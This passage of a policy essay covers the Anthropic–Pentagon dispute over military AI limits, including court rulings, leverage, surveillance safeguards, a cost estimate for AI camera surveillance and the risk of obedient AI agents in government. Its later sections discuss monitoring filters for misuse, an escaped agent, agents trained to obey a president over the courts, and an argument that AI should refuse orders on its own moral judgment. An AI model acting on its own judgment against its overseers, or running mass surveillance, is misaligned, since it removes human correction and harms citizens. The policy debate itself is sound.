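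Two days after the government's filing, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Department did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposted his remarks, adds that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the government also wanted the company's technology. In April, senior White House officials and Amodei were discussing how to work together on Mythos, a new model that is good at finding security flaws.

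### Who should have the last word

Michael argues that the Department's suppliers mostly build weapons and support military operations, so relying on Claude puts their work at risk if they can't use it for those purposes. He also says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its usage limits. Anthropic denies wanting any role in military decisions, and the California court found no evidence that it had sought one beyond those limits. But having to call the company, even occasionally, could matter during a missile attack.

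Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who joined several other people in filing a brief in support of Anthropic, accepts much of this. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he writes that as defence secretary he would probably have refused the deal too. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military satellite internet on condition that he could cut it off during any war Congress had not authorised. No army could let a contractor have that power, however reasonable the condition sounds. Patel objects that the government threatened to destroy Anthropic when it could have bought from somebody else.

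Ball makes the same distinction. He accepts that the Department may ask for a clause allowing all lawful uses, although he says such a clause is unusual and leaves open who decides what is lawful. He says that in practice the administration decides until a court stops it. He considers the punishment an attack on private property, and possibly on free speech, because officials kept mentioning the company's politics. He also expects informal pressure that is hard to challenge in court. Anthropic has alleged that officials called its customers and urged them to leave.

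Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the government's reaction was predictable. AI executives have compared their technology to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argues that if a private company had built such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy the company. His argument is about how states behave, so objections about property rights don't refute it. It also fits the bargaining model, in which a party that fears losing its leverage has a reason to act early.

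Patel replies that AI resembles industrialisation more than a bomb. Factories made chemical weapons and bombers possible, and free countries restricted those weapons without letting the state take over every factory. He adds that the government could have turned to about half a dozen other developers, so no company had a veto. He concedes that if a single organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. He and Thompson therefore disagree mostly about how many suppliers there will be, which depends on whether one developer can get far ahead of the rest.

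Patel doesn't want the government to have sole control either. He fears that officials would stretch vague terms in AI safety laws, such as "autonomy risk", to forbid models that refuse to help with political persecution. The D.C. Circuit's later decision suggests that a government may not need new laws to do this. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that officials could now use the procurement law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

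Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, puts more trust in technical safeguards. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak says the agreement rules out using OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons or to conduct domestic mass surveillance, including by analyzing purchased data. For now, it also excludes work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Ball, who spoke before much was public, understood that the contract gave weaker protection than Anthropic had wanted and that OpenAI was relying on its models to refuse. Barak agrees that the wording matters less than the safeguards and OpenAI's ability to monitor use.

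Barak argues that such safeguards need not be perfect, because mass surveillance requires so many requests. If a filter flagged only one improper request in a thousand, independently each time, a programme that made 5,000 of them would have a more than 99% chance of being flagged at least once. But a flag only helps if someone with the right security clearance sees it and can act on it. Barak admits that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. His employer also benefits if people believe its safeguards work.

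### The price of watching every camera

Patel estimates that an AI model could watch every security camera in the United States for about $30 billion a year. He assumes 100 million cameras, one image from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per image and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

- Images per camera: 31,536,000 / 10 = 3,153,600
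- Tokens per camera: 3,153,600 × 1,000 = about 3.15 billion
- Cost per camera: 3,153.6 million tokens × $0.10 per million = about $315
- Cost of all cameras: $315 × 100 million = about $31.5 billion

Patel's arithmetic is right, but the estimate covers only reading the images. The government would also have to get access to the cameras, many of which belong to shops and households, and pay to transmit and store the pictures. The model's written notes, at 20 tokens per image and 40 cents per million tokens, would add only 8% to the bill.

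Computing power is a bigger obstacle than the price suggests. The scheme would process 864 trillion tokens a day, about 45 times the 19 trillion that Denain and colleagues used as a middle value for OpenAI in 2025. A small model reading images needs much less computing power per token than GPT-5, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in tokens, but nobody could simply order this much capacity at the listed price.

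Patel then assumes that the price falls tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to about $315 million in 2028 and $3 million in 2030. Epoch AI's figure for the decline since 2023 is even higher, at 13-fold a year. If prices only halved every year, the cost in 2030 would still be about $2 billion, less than a fifth of what the FBI spends in a year. A government could also monitor only the million cameras nearest to government buildings, universities and party offices, which would cost $315 million at today's price.

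The comparison with human labour supports his main point. If one guard could watch 20 screens, covering 100 million cameras around the clock would take about 21 million guards working 40 hours a week. At $40,000 each, they would cost $840 billion a year. Some would also tell journalists about the surveillance. AI could replace all these guards long before any system was superintelligent.

### Where the leverage came from

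The Department's own contract gave it little leverage over Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and Amodei offered to help the Department move to another supplier. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its customers also sell to the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. The government's leverage came from other companies' dependence on federal money, which explains why Hegseth went beyond cancelling the contract.

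Patel lists other ways the government could pressure Anthropic. Federal officials influence permits for the power plants that data centres need, and they enforce competition law. They could also give contracts to chip and cloud companies on the unspoken condition that those companies stop working with Anthropic. He thinks this leverage could weaken as AI spreads. If Claude had written much of the code behind a cloud service, the provider might find it easier to give up its Pentagon contract than to remove Claude. That would protect Anthropic from the government but also make Anthropic harder for anyone else to control.

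The punishment did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier might not have survived six months of uncertainty, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes the same point in its request for a rehearing.

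Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of some uses, but it couldn't stop the government from using other models for them. Ball says Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems when the dispute began, which gave the company some leverage. The Department reduced that leverage by signing with OpenAI. Patel expects open-weight models to be good enough for surveillance by 2028, so the government could use those even if every leading developer refused. He therefore thinks individual acts of courage matter mainly because they help establish a norm that a free government doesn't use AI in this way. Voters and legislators would then have to turn that norm into law.

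The courts were more effective. Judge Lin stopped the broadest punitive measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump's post, and the government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of her order. But no court could make the Department buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits. The courts also did not decide whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. Only Congress could settle that, by changing the law.

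Employees had some influence because AI companies still depend on them. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. Others signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. A letter or a single resignation does a company little harm. Staff achieved more in November 2023, when over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. The board gave in within days. But the employees used their leverage to restore their boss, against a board that was supposed to put humanity's interests above investors'.

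An earlier protest at Google also shows how rival companies limit what staff can achieve. In 2018 about 4,000 employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work.

### The accord, the new laws and the talks with China

Governments also responded to the wider fear of losing control of AI, which had grown after the break-in at Hugging Face. Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president, who had earlier blacklisted Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police".

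| Measure | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody, in law | Six companies | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Developers of frontier AI | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
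| US-China dialogue | Neither government | Each other | Announced 25 September 2026 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The administration could still use the pressure Patel describes to punish a company that broke its promises, but it could also use that pressure on a company that had kept them. The accord gives citizens no right to complain or sue, and it doesn't limit what the government does with AI.

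California and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company that has just raised $81.3 billion, so the duty to publish probably matters more than the fine. State laws are also vulnerable to federal challenge, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. Neither state can control how the American military uses AI models.

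The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. A company could avoid these rules by leaving Europe, but it would lose hundreds of millions of potential customers. The EU's leverage depends on Europeans remaining valuable customers, which they might not be in an economy where AI companies mostly sell to one another. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including the kinds of use Anthropic and the Department argued about.

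The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them an AI dialogue. The channel could prevent a war if one country mistook an escaped agent for an attack. But the agreement creates no inspectors and no limits on training, so it is far from the verifiable treaty that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose. It is also an agreement between governments, and citizens of the two countries have no part in it.

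### If agents did the officials' work

Human officials did little to restrain the government in February. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post, before any formal process had started. Staff at the State Department received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Judge Lin later found most of these cancellations unlawful. Most officials obey most orders, especially when the illegality is not obvious, though people who worry about obedient AI often compare it with officials who refuse unlawful orders. Replacing the officials with AI agents would have changed little in this case.

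The larger difference would be in enforcing court rulings. If developers had trained the agents to follow the president over the courts, a judge would have nobody to send to enforce an injunction. Courts could also be too slow, because an agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do almost four years of thinking in the 27 days before the first injunction.

Courts, journalists and legislators also need to find out what a government has done. Much of the evidence against the Department came from its own emails and memos, and Americans learned about the NSA's collection of their phone records because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI agents that will not leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. Its leaders could order audits of their political enemies. An agent handling one of these audits might see nothing wrong,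 since it would not know how the leaders chose whom to audit. A human inspector who reads the news might notice the pattern. Training every agent to follow the law wouldn't solve this unless some agents, or people outside the agency, could examine the cases together.

Patel concludes that AI systems need a robust morality of their own, and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. But the D.C. Circuit has now allowed the government to exclude a supplier partly because its training might lead a model to refuse. A government could use that power to favour developers whose agents never refuse, and those agents would be the most useful in an AI-enabled coup. An agent trained to refuse only unlawful orders should in principle satisfy a demand for all lawful uses. But the government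 and the agent could still disagree about what the law allows, and a government that wanted to avoid such disagreements could choose a supplier whose agents never refuse.

Employees would lose leverage too. If agents did nearly all of OpenAI's research, a mass resignation like the one its staff threatened in 2023 would remove some critics but barely delay the work. Laws that protect whistleblowers would remain in force, but fewer people would see anything worth reporting. Legislators could require companies and agencies to keep people in certain posts, with access to the records and the authority to stop the agents. But the companies and agencies would be paying those people for work that agents could do faster, so they would have a reason to seek the rule's repeal.
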